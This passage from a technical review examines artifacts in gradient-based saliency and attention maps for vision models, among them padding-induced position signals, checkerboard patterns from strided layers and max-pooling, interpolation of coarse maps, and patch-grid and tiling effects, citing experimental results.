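The size of this effect depends on the network and the input. The affected margin is twice as wide in ResNet-101 as in ResNet-50, and it takes up a larger share of a small image than of a large one. Uneven padding also makes the effect lopsided. In ResNet-50 with a 256-pixel input, pixels at the bottom right have fewer paths than those at the top left, whereas a 257-pixel input gives a symmetric map.

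### How networks get position from padding

In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether convolutional networks encode where features are in an image, even though each filter applies the same weights at every location. They froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained a small convolutional layer to predict each location's horizontal position from the networks' features. The correct output was the same for every image, a map of values increasing smoothly from left to right.

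On natural photographs, the predicted and true positions had a rank correlation of 0.742 for VGG16 and 0.933 for ResNet-152. The correlations were higher on completely black images (0.751 and 0.987), so the position information could not have come from image content. The same small layer reached only 0.012 when it received the photographs directly. Removing the padding from VGG16 lowered its correlation from 0.742 to 0.381.

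Alsallakh and colleagues suggest that uneven padding may be part of the explanation. It can't explain the VGG16 result, because a 224-pixel input meets that network's condition for even padding, but it may contribute to ResNet's higher score.

A weakness of the removal test is that VGG16 had learned its weights with padding in place. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) trained a small five-layer network from scratch with each type of padding. The table shows their results for horizontal position alongside the path counts from Alsallakh and colleagues.

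| Padding | Values beyond the edge | Paths from edge pixels | Correlation with true position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Fewer than inner pixels | 0.406 |
| Circular | Values from the opposite side | Same as inner pixels | 0.296 |
| Replicate | Copies of the outermost value | Same, if one pixel wide | 0.218 |
| Reflect | Mirror image without the outermost value | Fewer than inner pixels | 0.212 |
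| None | None | Far fewer than inner pixels | 0.204 |

Zero padding made position easiest to read, and reflect and replicate padding added almost nothing beyond what an unpadded network provides. Like any probe results, these don't show that the network uses the position information.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that networks can use padding to detect position. Their simplest network had one 5 × 5 filter, followed by a step that kept only the largest response in the image. It learned to tell with perfect accuracy whether a picture was in the top left or the bottom right of a black canvas.

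For example, suppose an image has a single bright pixel and only the filter's bottom-right weight is non-zero. The filter responds when its centre is two rows above and two columns to the left of that pixel. If the pixel is in the bottom-right corner, the filter can be centred there. If it is in the top-left corner, the centre would have to lie outside the image, so there is no response.

In a second test, a small network had to tell whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, one order always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. With zero padding, the network scored 99.8% on new images with the same arrangement and 8.4% when top and bottom were swapped. It had learned the blocks' vertical position instead of their order. With circular padding, it scored 73.7% on both sets.

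The network without padding did even worse on the swapped images, at 0.2%. This result qualifies the conclusion that networks get their position information from zero padding. An unpadded 3 × 3 filter never places its centre on the outermost row, so it applies only some of its weights to that row, and a network can learn to use this difference to infer position. The probe experiments measured whether position was readable at each location, so a low probe score doesn't guarantee that a network ignores position. Kayhan and van Gemert's remedy was *full padding*, which adds enough zeros for the filter to apply every weight to every pixel. The network with full padding scored 89.7% on both sets.

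The effect also reaches far into the image. A ResNet-18 could still tell the two corners of the canvas apart after the researchers added a black border 128 pixels wide, and every pixel in a 224-pixel image is within 112 pixels of an edge. These tasks rewarded the use of position, so they show that networks can use it but not how much an ordinary classifier does. Kayhan and van Gemert found smaller benefits from full padding on real photographs. On shifted images from 200 ImageNet classes, it raised ResNet-34's accuracy from 82.1% to 85.7% and ResNet-101's from 87.0% to 87.8%.

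A feature that is active over the sky may therefore respond partly to the top of the image. If a researcher runs a whole photograph through a network and then cuts out the features for one region, those features can still contain the region's position, so two regions may look similar because they were in the same place in their photographs. Cropping the region before running the network removes its original position but gives the crop new edges. Vision transformers receive position more directly, through their position embeddings.

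### Masking border gradients in RectGrad

Some explanation methods are meant to remove border patterns from the heatmap itself. One is Rectified Gradient (RectGrad), from *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019). It works backward through the network and keeps the gradient only at units that appear to matter most for the class. At each layer, it keeps the incoming gradient R where a × R exceeds a threshold, where a is the unit's activation, and sets R to zero elsewhere.

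Padding can disrupt this selection. If zeros are unusual inputs for a layer, the activations along its border can be very large, and so can a × R. In their main comparisons, Kim and colleagues kept only the top 2% of units. On a 28 × 28 map, that averages about 16 positions per channel, while the border alone has 108. Strong border activations could therefore displace the object's activations from the selection.

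Kim and colleagues' correction, the "padding trick", sets the gradient to zero along the border of the map before passing it back through each padded convolution. This may give real features near the edge weaker scores. They mention this risk but did not find it a significant problem in their experiments. The risk should be greatest in deep layers, where the border makes up more of the map. On a 7 × 7 map, 24 of the 49 cells are on the border.

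Masking border activations makes sense if they are irrelevant to the decision. In the traffic-light detector they affected the decision, and masking them would have produced a cleaner heatmap while hiding the reason for the failure. Anyone who masks border activations should report it, and should not treat a faint edge in the heatmap as evidence that the edge was unimportant.

### Do newer convolutional models show these effects?

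Most of the recent evidence comes from image generators. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Position Encoding in Diffusion U-Net for Training-free High-resolution Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion 2.1, which makes images by gradually removing noise with a U-Net. The U-Net's attention layers have no position embeddings. The team trained a linear layer to recover each location's coordinates from the U-Net's features. The error was 0.006 with zero padding, 0.033 with circular padding and 0.077 with random features, so zero padding supplied much of the position information.

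The team also inserted lines of zero padding in the middle of the feature maps. The generated images split along these lines into separate scenes, with sky or ground placed according to which side of a region had the zeros. When the team replaced zero padding with other types, the images lost their coherent layout. This may be partly because the trained model was unfamiliar with the new padding. Unfamiliarity is a weaker explanation for the effect of the inserted lines, because they produced orderly new scenes and not just damage.

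Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, avoided the problem of unfamiliar padding by training small generators with circular padding from the start. When trained on handwritten digits, these generators produced images that looked more like textures and less like separate digits. The experiments also suggest that networks do not always use the positional information available to them. A U-Net can in principle compute the exact location of every pixel, but theirs appeared to do so only when trained on CelebA, a set of face photographs in which eyes and mouths usually appear in the same places. On the other three datasets, its behaviour fitted a theory in which only areas near the border have information about their location.

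*Physics-based machine learning for mantle convection simulations* (2025) reports that zero and replicate padding caused errors at the boundaries of a simulated planetary interior. These errors grew into false "bubbles" of hot material that made the simulation unstable. Separate learned filters for the edges and corners replaced the standard padding.

Networks can also learn to compensate for padding. In *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025), a network that sharpens low-resolution images had roughly the same error near the edges with every type of padding tested, including zeros. Its overall error was slightly higher with zeros, perhaps because compensating used some of the network's capacity. A border pattern inside a network therefore doesn't always harm its output.

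No published study appears to have repeated the traffic-light or position tests on recent convolutional classifiers such as ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt should avoid uneven padding, because it shrinks its maps with unpadded filters that fit a 224-pixel input exactly. But zero padding may still affect it. Its main filters are 7 × 7 with padding 3, and on its last maps, which are also 7 × 7, they overlap the zeros at every position except the centre.

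## Grid patterns in gradient maps

Padding mostly affects a gradient map near its edges. Another pattern, called checkerboard noise, can cover the whole map with a regular grid of brighter and darker pixels. It comes from the layers that shrink a network's feature maps.

### Why neighbouring pixels get unequal gradients

Software computes a gradient map by working backward through the layers from the class score. At a convolutional layer, it multiplies the gradient at each output position by the filter's weights and adds the results to the gradients of the input positions that the filter covered there. With a stride of 1, the filter covers all input positions away from the edge equally often, but with a larger stride it may cover some more often than others.

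A filter three values wide that moves two positions at a time along a row covers positions 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Positions 3 and 5 receive gradient from two filter placements, while position 4 receives it from only one. If all the weights are 1, the gradients along a long row alternate between 1 and 2. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so some pixels receive four times the gradient of others. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced grids in computer-generated images to this uneven overlap and pointed out that it also arises in gradients.

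Even coverage does not prevent the pattern. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) take a 16 × 16 image of ones and a 2 × 2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1. With a stride of 2, the filter makes 64 stops that never overlap. Each output is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, and the outputs add up to 128. Every pixel meets exactly one weight, and that weight is its gradient with respect to the sum. The top-left corner of the gradient map looks like this:

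```
1   1   1   1
1  -1   1  -1
1   1   1   1
1  -1   1  -1
```

Of the pixels, 192 have a gradient of 1 and 64 have a gradient of −1. The image is uniform, so the pattern comes from the filter and its stride. With a stride of 1, the filter would apply all four weights to each pixel away from the edge, giving it a gradient of 2.

A 1 × 1 filter with a stride of 2 is the extreme case because it skips three quarters of the positions. *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) points out that ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both contain such filters. In these networks, larger filters running in parallel still reach the skipped positions.

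Max-pooling creates a less regular pattern. It keeps only the largest value in each block, so during backpropagation that position gets the whole gradient and the others get none. If a block contains 5.0, 4.9, 1.0 and 0.0, the 5.0 gets the whole gradient even though the 4.9 is almost as large. Average pooling would give each position a quarter of the gradient.

These grids appear at several scales. A ResNet halves the resolution of its feature maps five times, so the first reduction can create a pattern that repeats every 2 input pixels and the last a pattern that repeats every 32. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) notes that checkerboards can also affect the filters a network learns, because training uses gradients too.

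### Tracing the fine detail to its source

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured how much fine detail different explanation methods produce, using the Fourier transform to rewrite each map as a sum of waves. Low frequencies describe broad shapes, and high frequencies rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. Averaged over 1,000 images, gradient-based maps had more high-frequency content than perturbation-based maps, which are made by hiding parts of an image and recording how the output changes. Grad-CAM fell in between.

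This comparison doesn't show which maps are right. Taking a derivative always amplifies high frequencies. The derivative of sin(ωx) is ω cos(ωx), so a wave with ten times the frequency comes out ten times as strong. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves a general version of this, and also that perturbing the input suppresses high frequencies. A method that hides large patches can't show detail much finer than the patches. Some of the difference between the maps would therefore exist even in a network without strides or pooling.

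Tracing the gradient backward through ResNet-50 layer by layer gives more direct evidence. The gradient's high-frequency content jumped at the downsampling steps and stayed fairly stable between them. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so the pattern can appear without training. Herdt and colleagues (2023) found related noise in images reconstructed from an untrained ResNet-34.

When Muzellec and colleagues replaced max-pooling with average pooling, the high-frequency content dropped sharply. They attribute this content mainly to max-pooling, but according to their appendix, they also replaced the ResNet's strided convolutions with average pooling, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

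Their experiments with VGG16 isolate the effect of pooling better, because that network shrinks its feature maps only by max-pooling. Switching to average pooling removed the visible checkerboard here too. Keeping max-pooling but reducing its stride from 2 to 1 also lowered the high-frequency content, so both the stride and the use of a maximum matter.

### Filtering the gradient

The team's remedy, FORGrad, removes all frequencies above a cutoff σ from the gradient before the explanation method uses it. They chose the cutoff separately for each combination of network and method by trying a range of values on 1,280 ImageNet images:

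σ* = the σ that maximises the average of (insertion score − deletion score)

Insertion tracks the class probability as pixels are added to a blank image in order of importance, and deletion tracks it as they are removed (see "What randomization and masking tests can detect"). A good map should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score. For one method on a ResNet, the best cutoff was 10, on a scale where 224 leaves the gradient unfiltered. Such a low cutoff removes far more than the two-pixel checkerboard. It may also remove the coarser grids from deeper layers, along with any real detail at the same frequencies.

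The table gives the combined score on 1,280 other images, before and after filtering. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients. RISE is a perturbation method that hides random regions of the image.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.18 → 0.27 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
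| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | −0.09 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.15 |
| RISE, unfiltered | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

Integrated gradients got worse on ConvNeXt, although Muzellec and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. The search could have chosen no filtering, so this drop means that the cutoff that was best on one set of images made the results worse on another. ConvNeXt has no max-pooling, but it shrinks its maps with 2 × 2 filters and a stride of 2, which can produce a grid on their own, as in the small example above.

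*Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025), which proposes a rival method, objects that FORGrad uses the same cutoff for every image and can only suppress high frequencies. This could matter for classes the network recognises by fine texture, such as fur. No independent group appears to have published a replication of the score gains.

### Was the removed detail meaningless?

Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the part of the gradient that the filter removed was noise, based partly on a test of how well gradients predict the model's output after a small change to the image. For a small change ε to the image x, the output should be close to f(x) + ε·∇f(x). Predictions with the filtered gradient were almost as accurate as with the original one, while predictions with zeros, random noise or a shuffled gradient were much worse.

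However, the result depends on which changes the test includes. In the 16 × 16 example, the strongest possible filter would leave only the average gradient, which is 0.5 at every pixel. Here is how it would predict two changes:

| Change | True effect on the sum | Prediction from the filtered gradient |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 pixels brighten by 0.1 | +12.8 | +12.8 |
| Only the 64 pixels with gradient −1 brighten by 0.1 | −6.4 | +3.2 |

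The checkerboard correctly describes how this tiny network responds, but it contains no information about the image, so a viewer who takes it for something in the scene is misreading it. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually change together, so a filtered gradient may be good enough for most natural changes. It would be a poor guide to deliberate pixel-level attacks. Odena and colleagues suggested that checkerboard gradients might make networks more vulnerable to such attacks, but did not test this.

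The insertion and deletion scores are weaker evidence than they look. The team chose the cutoff to maximise the same score that they then reported, although on different images. The gain also came almost entirely from insertion. When the test used random noise as the blank image, filtering raised gradient saliency's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37, but its deletion score worsened slightly, from 0.08 to 0.09 (lower is better). Of seven gradient methods, six improved on insertion and only one on deletion. If the filter had removed only noise, the ranking of pixels should have become more accurate and both scores should have improved.

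Smoothness could explain this split. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) observes that spread-out maps tend to do well on insertion and sharper maps on deletion. In insertion, a smooth map adds whole regions to the blank image, and a network can recognise these more easily than scattered dots. In deletion, scattered gaps may do more damage than one compact hole.

Muzellec and colleagues checked whether the score favors smooth maps by scoring random ones. Smooth blobs in random places got a combined score of −0.018, and the same pixels scattered across the image got 0.041, so the score doesn't reward every smooth map. But this doesn't test whether smoothing raises the score of a map that is already roughly right. A better control would apply the filter to a network without checkerboards, such as one that shrinks its feature maps by averaging. If that network's scores rose just as much, the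 gain would not depend on removing artifacts.

A test that doesn't use insertion or deletion gives some support for smoothing. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) combined several pictures into a grid and checked whether the maps highlighted the picture of the right class. Blurring the maps often improved their scores considerably, particularly in networks without batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales activations. In a stricter version, where the other pictures could not affect the output, blurring lowered the scores because it spread some of the highlighting into neighbouring pictures. Smoothing can therefore make a map better at showing which region mattered while adding false highlights just outside it.

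### Fine detail from other parts of the network

Like shrinking layers, ReLU and batch normalisation can add fine detail to gradient maps. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025), Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues trained small convolutional networks in which they replaced ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with the smooth curve (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)). On a small subset of ImageNet, this roughly halved the average frequency of the raw gradient, from 0.390 to 0.202 on their scale. Batch normalisation generally made the gradient much rougher.

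They argue that a noisy gradient reflects a network's real reliance on rapid changes in its input, so smoothing the map makes it less faithful. They call the resulting difference the "explanation gap" and estimate it from the change in average frequency. SmoothGrad's gap was 0.017 on ResNet-50 but only 0.001 on a vision transformer, whose raw gradient was already smoother. The raw gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so this measure can't be used to judge whether the raw gradient is a useful explanation. It also counts removing a checkerboard and removing real texture as the same kind of loss.

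The two accounts are compatible. A network can be more sensitive to one pixel than to its neighbour because of its stride, not because of anything it learned about images. Calling the pattern "noise" is misleading because the difference in sensitivity is real, and "reliance" can also mislead by suggesting that the network learned it.

### Changing the layers instead

Herdt and colleagues tried to remove the checkerboard where it arises. They worked with maps computed at hidden layers, where the pattern was often strong enough to dominate the map, and tested three repairs:

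- **Averaged gradients:** at each strided convolution, shift the gradient by zero or one position in each direction and average the four versions. In the 2 × 2 example, this gives every pixel a gradient of 0.5. The model's predictions stay the same.
- **Averaged forward pass:** run each strided convolution on four shifted copies of its input and average the outputs, which changes the predictions.
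- **Surrogate layers:** replace each strided convolution with two stride-1 convolutions and a bilinear shrinking step between them, trained to reproduce the original layer's output.

All three left the network's first strided convolution unchanged. The table shows the results for DeepLift, which compares activations with those for a reference image. Total variation measures the differences between neighbouring values, so a lower figure means a smoother map.

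| Repair | ResNet-50 accuracy (originally 76.15%) | Total variation | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradients | 76.15% | −13.9% | +0.84% | +16.2% |
| Averaged forward pass | 73.00% | −17.2% | −7.02% | +44.2% |
| Surrogate layers | 76.05% | −10.5% | +2.14% | +11.8% |

The surrogate kept almost all of the accuracy, but its deletion score got worse, much as the scores of most methods did with FORGrad. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original model may really depend more on some pixels because of its strided layers, while the surrogate uses pixels more evenly. If so, the smoother map explains the surrogate well but the original less exactly.

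Deploying the modified model avoids this mismatch. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) does this with B-cos networks, which are designed to compute a map of each pixel's contribution. Strided convolutions put visible grids into these maps, so the paper replaces those convolutions with stride-1 convolutions followed by a downsampling step that prevents aliasing. It uses two versions of this step. BlurPool blurs the feature map before shrinking it, and ASAP removes the feature map's high frequencies.

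The grids disappeared, and the overlap between the maps of a ResNet-50 trained to detect pneumonia and boxes marking the affected areas rose from 4.7% to 10.6% with BlurPool and 9.6% with ASAP. However, the share of positive evidence inside the boxes fell from 24.1% to 20.1% with BlurPool and 21.1% with ASAP. The overlap measure counts only pixels above half of the map's range, so a few isolated bright pixels can raise the cutoff and leave very little area to compare. A smoother map can therefore score higher without having a larger share of its positive evidence inside the boxes.

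Both measures improved on a larger network, ConvNeXt-base, but the modified networks lost some performance. ResNet-50's accuracy on pneumonia fell from 80.5% to 79.2% with BlurPool and 79.9% with ASAP, and its mean average precision on a dataset with 14 types of finding fell from 53.5% to about 48%.

### Grids in vision transformers

A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches turns them into tokens through a step equivalent to a convolution with a 16 × 16 filter and a stride of 16. As in the 2 × 2 example, each pixel is multiplied only by the weights for its position in the patch. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found a visible patch structure in gradient-based maps from such a transformer and traced it to this step. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that filtering helped less on the vision transformer because such models have no max-pooling or strided layers, but the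 patch step acts as a strided layer.

Attention can also add patterns to gradient maps. *Does Explainability Transfer?* describes a fine texture in maps from Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows. The texture appeared to line up with the windows, though this was judged only by eye. *DAVE* (2026) treats patch and attention patterns as a general problem for transformer explanations and tries to separate them from the rest of the gradient. A filter designed for pixel-level checkerboards may miss these patterns, because a grid of 16-pixel patches repeats only 14 times across a 224-pixel image.

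## Patch size, input resolution and enlarged maps

A gradient map has one value for every input pixel. Grad-CAM and attention maps have far fewer values, and software fills in the rest to enlarge them to the size of the image. This can make a coarse map look as detailed as the photograph beneath it.

### What a coarse map can locate

The 7 × 7 grid in this table is the size of a ResNet's last feature maps. The 16 × 16 grid belongs to transformers with 14-pixel patches, such as DINOv2. (Patches of 16 pixels give a 14 × 14 grid, so the two are easy to mix up.)

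| On a 224 × 224 input | 7 × 7 grid | 16 × 16 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Computed values | 49 | 256 |
| Width of a cell | 32 pixels | 14 pixels |
| Input pixels per value | 1,024 | 196 |
| Share of the enlarged map that software fills in | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Cells along a dog 77 pixels long | 3 or 4 | 6 or 7 |
| Distance from a cell's centre to its corner | 23 pixels | 10 pixels |

The 7 × 7 map may separate the dog's head from its tail, but not its eye from its ear. Neither grid can trace the dog's outline. Actual localization can be even less precise, because each value also depends on pixels outside its own cell.

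### How enlargement draws outlines

Suppose one cell of a 7 × 7 map has the value 1 and all the others are zero. Nearest-neighbour enlargement draws a square 32 pixels wide. Bilinear enlargement spreads the highlight over a square 64 pixels wide, fading to zero at the centres of the neighbouring cells. The value at a point x pixels across and y pixels up from the cell's centre is (1 − |x|/32)(1 − |y|/32). If the palette turns red above 0.5, the viewer sees a rounded red blob. The formula produces that curve from the single number the network computed there, though the blob may seem to follow the skull if it lies over a dog's head.

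Cubic enlargement can also move the peak. This table enlarges a row of seven cells with the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, using the cubic filter in OpenCV:

| Position in the row | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the third cell | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Border between third and fourth | 1 | 1 | 1.19 |
| Border between fourth and fifth | Jumps from 1 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Border between fifth and sixth | 0 | 0 | −0.09 |

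The cubic version peaks on a border between cells, where the network computed no value. If the plotting code then rescales the map to a maximum of 1, the centres of the two active cells drop to 0.84.

*TAB* shows how plotting choices can affect a published score. It covers models that compare two images and describe what changed. If nothing changed, the attention map should be empty, so a map for an unchanged pair counted as correct only if all its values were zero. CLIP4IDC, one of these models, scored 0% on unchanged pairs with the older plotting code, which enlarged maps by cubic interpolation. It scored 96.2% with nearest-neighbour enlargement and a threshold that removed low values. On pairs with a real change, its score rose from 80.0% to 84.1%.

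Interpolation probably explains little of that jump. Softmax gives every patch a weight above zero, so nearest-neighbour enlargement without a threshold would probably have scored close to 0% too. The older code also rounded each value down to a whole number before enlarging the map, while the new code kept the decimals. A fair comparison would apply the same threshold and number format to both methods, which *TAB* does not do. Its example maps are more direct evidence of interpolation's effect, because for an unchanged pair the cubic version has more non-zero areas than the nearest-neighbour version. Still, the same model appeared to attend to a change in every unchanged pair or in almost none, depending on the post-processing code.

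### Moving an object by less than a patch

A transformer's patch grid stays fixed while objects move across it. For example, suppose a row of pixels is cut into patches of four and contains a bright bar two pixels wide. One number in each patch token is the weighted sum of the patch's four pixels, with weights 1, 2, −1 and −2.

| Bar moves right by | First patch | Second patch | Token values |
|---|---|---|---|
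| 0 pixels | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 and 0 |
| 1 pixel | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −30 and 0 |
| 2 pixels | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 10, 0, 0, 0 | −20 and 10 |
| 4 pixels | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0 and 10 |

Shifting the image by a whole patch moves the value 10 to the next token, while smaller shifts produce new values. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023) proves the general rule for images that wrap around at the edges. Position embeddings stay with the grid when the image moves, as *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) points out, so the same content gets a different position embedding even after a whole-patch shift.

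These changes seem to have little effect on the predicted label. *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (2021) shifted images by up to 16 pixels and found only minor drops in accuracy, about the same for transformers as for convolutional networks. However, the tokens and the heatmap may change even when the label stays the same.

Tasks that need an answer for every pixel are more sensitive to the position of the patch grid. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, ran trained models with the grid in four positions, half a patch apart, then realigned the outputs and averaged them. On ADE20K, a set of photographs with a label for every pixel, this raised the mean overlap between predicted and true regions from 48.8% to 49.6% for DINOv3 and from 43.8% to 45.2% for DINOv2. It also raised DINOv2's accuracy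 at matching points between two pictures of the same scene from 24.4% to 28.2%.

Averaging several predictions often helps for other reasons, so Ercan also tested ordinary image shifts. On street scenes, a single run scored 52.9%, averaging over four whole-pixel shifts scored 53.2%, and averaging over the four grid positions scored 53.5%. However, shifting an image by a few pixels also changes its alignment with the grid, so shifts by whole patches would have been a better control.

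Ercan's paper predicts that the instability will be greatest near object boundaries. For a DINOv3 model trained on video-game streets and tested on real ones, the gain was only slightly larger within five pixels of a boundary (0.97 points) than overall (0.82 points), though the boundary scores were much lower to begin with.

The same procedure can test a heatmap. A researcher can shift the image by several fractions of a patch, compute a map each time and realign the maps. Any highlight that appears or disappears as the image shifts depends on the patch grid. *Sub-token ViT Embedding via Stochastic Resonance Transformers* (2023) combines features from such shifted copies into a finer map. The extra detail comes from more runs of the network, so it is better founded than interpolated detail. Changing the architecture is another option. The transformer in *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) was about 99%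 consistent when images moved by fractions of a pixel, but it required extra computation.

### Running a model at another resolution

A larger input image also produces more values. *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) enlarges each image in steps from 224 to about 1,000 pixels and averages the activations and gradients from all the copies that keep the original label. At 1,000 pixels, a ResNet's last feature maps are about 32 × 32. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the highest point of the CAMERAS map fell inside the right object 69.9% of the time, compared with 57.3% for Grad-CAM. With the older VGG16 network, the rate rose only from 54.2% to 55.4%.

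The method also kept a separate gradient for each position, whereas Grad-CAM averages them, so the gain may not come from resolution alone. A network can respond differently to a dog more than four times as large, so the averaged map partly explains its behaviour on the enlarged copies rather than on the original image. Jalwana and colleagues argue that larger copies must make the map more accurate because they need less interpolation, but that reasoning depends on every copy giving a sharper sample of the same map.

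A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, trained at 224 pixels, learns a 14 × 14 grid of position embeddings. At 448 pixels, it needs a 28 × 28 grid. The usual solution, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced, is to stretch the learned grid by interpolation. The model then uses blended embeddings that it did not see in training, and each patch covers only a quarter as much of the scene.

*Window Attention is Bugged* (2023) describes damage that further training at the new size did not repair. In its early layers, a transformer called Hiera computes attention inside windows of 8 × 8 tokens, and its learned position embeddings contained a pattern that repeated every 8 tokens. Enlarging the input from 224 to 256 pixels stretches the embedding grid from 56 to 64 tokens across, so the pattern repeats every 8 × 64/56 ≈ 9.1 tokens while the windows stay 8 tokens wide.

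After fine-tuning, Hiera's ImageNet accuracy was 85.6% at 224 pixels and 85.2% at 256, although larger images usually improve accuracy. A corrected version, which repeats the window pattern and stretches only a separate embedding for the whole image, scored 85.7% at 224 pixels and 86.0% at 256. Plain vision transformers have no windows, so they avoid this mismatch.

In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) separated some of the effects of image size in ten current vision-language models. They asked the models 1,000 questions about images and either enlarged each image or placed it unchanged on a larger white canvas. Qwen3-VL-8B kept an average of 68% of its originally correct answers when the image was enlarged, and 87% when it was centered on a canvas extended in both directions. Pixtral-12B showed the opposite pattern, keeping 89% with enlarged images and 71% with the extended canvas.

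Extending the canvas in only one direction hurt most models more, although it added fewer patches. Pixtral kept 52% of its correct answers. Schild and de Melo conclude that unusual proportions, which disrupt the position signals, do more harm than extra patches. Patch alignment also seems to be a minor factor. Placing the image in the top-left corner preserves its alignment in models that don't resize, yet all ten models did slightly worse with the image there than in the middle.

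A wrong answer at one size is therefore weak evidence that a model can't recognise something. Llama-3.2-11B got about half of the questions wrong at the original size, but it got every version wrong for only 11.4% of questions. Some of the difference is probably luck, because the model had many attempts at each question and some benchmarks use yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.

### Attention maps made at high resolution

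Researchers sometimes run a model on a larger image only to get a clearer figure. Baxevanakis and colleagues made maps at each model's usual input size and at 800 × 800 pixels, and used high resolution in several figures "for better visualization". An 800 × 800 input gives a model with 16-pixel patches 2,500 patches, compared with 196 at a training size of 224 × 224.

The larger map therefore comes from a different computation, with interpolated position embeddings and attention weights spread over more patches. If attention were even, each patch would get 0.51% at the usual size and 0.04% at 800 pixels. A clear sky also fills many more patches, which could affect where high-norm tokens appear, since they often occur in uniform areas. Shi and colleagues tested the separate effect of patch size during training (see "What attention maps show once registers are added").

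The high-resolution maps can still be correct, but only as evidence about the model at 800 pixels. Baxevanakis and colleagues do not compare the two sizes numerically. A simple check would be to average the 50 × 50 map down to 14 × 14, compare it with the map made at 224 pixels, and confirm that the model gives the same label at both sizes. A paper that reports accuracy at 224 pixels and shows maps from 800 pixels should state both sizes in the caption.

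### Images cut into tiles

Many vision-language models cut a large image into tiles, encode each tile separately and pass the results to a language model. An object that crosses a seam between tiles reaches the encoder in pieces. *HiRes-LLaVA* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) shows an example in which a seam ran through the number 1.14 in a chart, and the model Monkey read it as 1.4.

Few studies have measured seam effects directly. Huang and colleagues placed objects, words and numbers at nine positions on a blank canvas that divided exactly into four tiles. Four of the positions were inside a tile and five were on a seam. The models had to identify the items, count them or describe where they were.

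| Model | Accuracy inside a tile | Accuracy on a seam |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 66.2% | 58.2% |
| Monkey | 63.2% | 57.4% |
| XComposer | 68.0% | 59.2% |
| HiRes-LLaVA (224-pixel tiles) | 66.5% | 62.0% |

HiRes-LLaVA, the team's own model, lets information pass between tiles during encoding, which reduced the loss but did not remove it. The seam positions were also closer to the middle of the canvas, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of seams from that of location. Location alone is an unlikely explanation, since the models in *Can't Find Waldo* did slightly better with centred images. Moving the seam while keeping the object still would separate the two effects. The models are from 2024 or earlier and the images are very simple, so the loss may be larger or smaller in newer systems or with real photographs.

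*FILA* (2024) traces the damage to the encoding step, because combining the tiles' features afterwards helped only a little. Adding a smaller copy of the whole image can restore some context. In *Image Tiling for High-Resolution Reasoning* (2025), a 3 × 3 split without that copy did poorly at judging which objects were present. A 2 × 2 split raised accuracy on illustrated science questions from 71.3% to 73.5%, but every tiled version did worse than the untiled model on questions about text in images.

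Pathology software also cuts microscope slides into tiles, because a whole slide can contain billions of pixels. Many heatmaps of slides give each tile one colour, so they can't show which cells within a tile mattered. The seams between tiles also cut through many tissue structures. If a structure d pixels across lies at random on a grid of tiles T pixels wide, the chance that a seam crosses it is about 1 − (1 − d/T)². With 224-pixel tiles, the chance is 25% for a structure 30 pixels across and 69% for one 100 pixels across.

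The size of this effect on slide heatmaps is poorly documented and can't be estimated from the vision-language results. Researchers can test their own maps by shifting the tile grid by half a tile and recomputing them. A highlight caused by the tissue should stay over the same tissue, while one caused by a seam between tiles should move or disappear.

### Cropping, stretching and localization scores

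Preprocessing can also affect the scores researchers use to compare heatmaps. A common test compares a box around the highlighted area with a box that a person drew around the object. The result counts as correct if the overlap between the boxes is more than half of the total area they cover.

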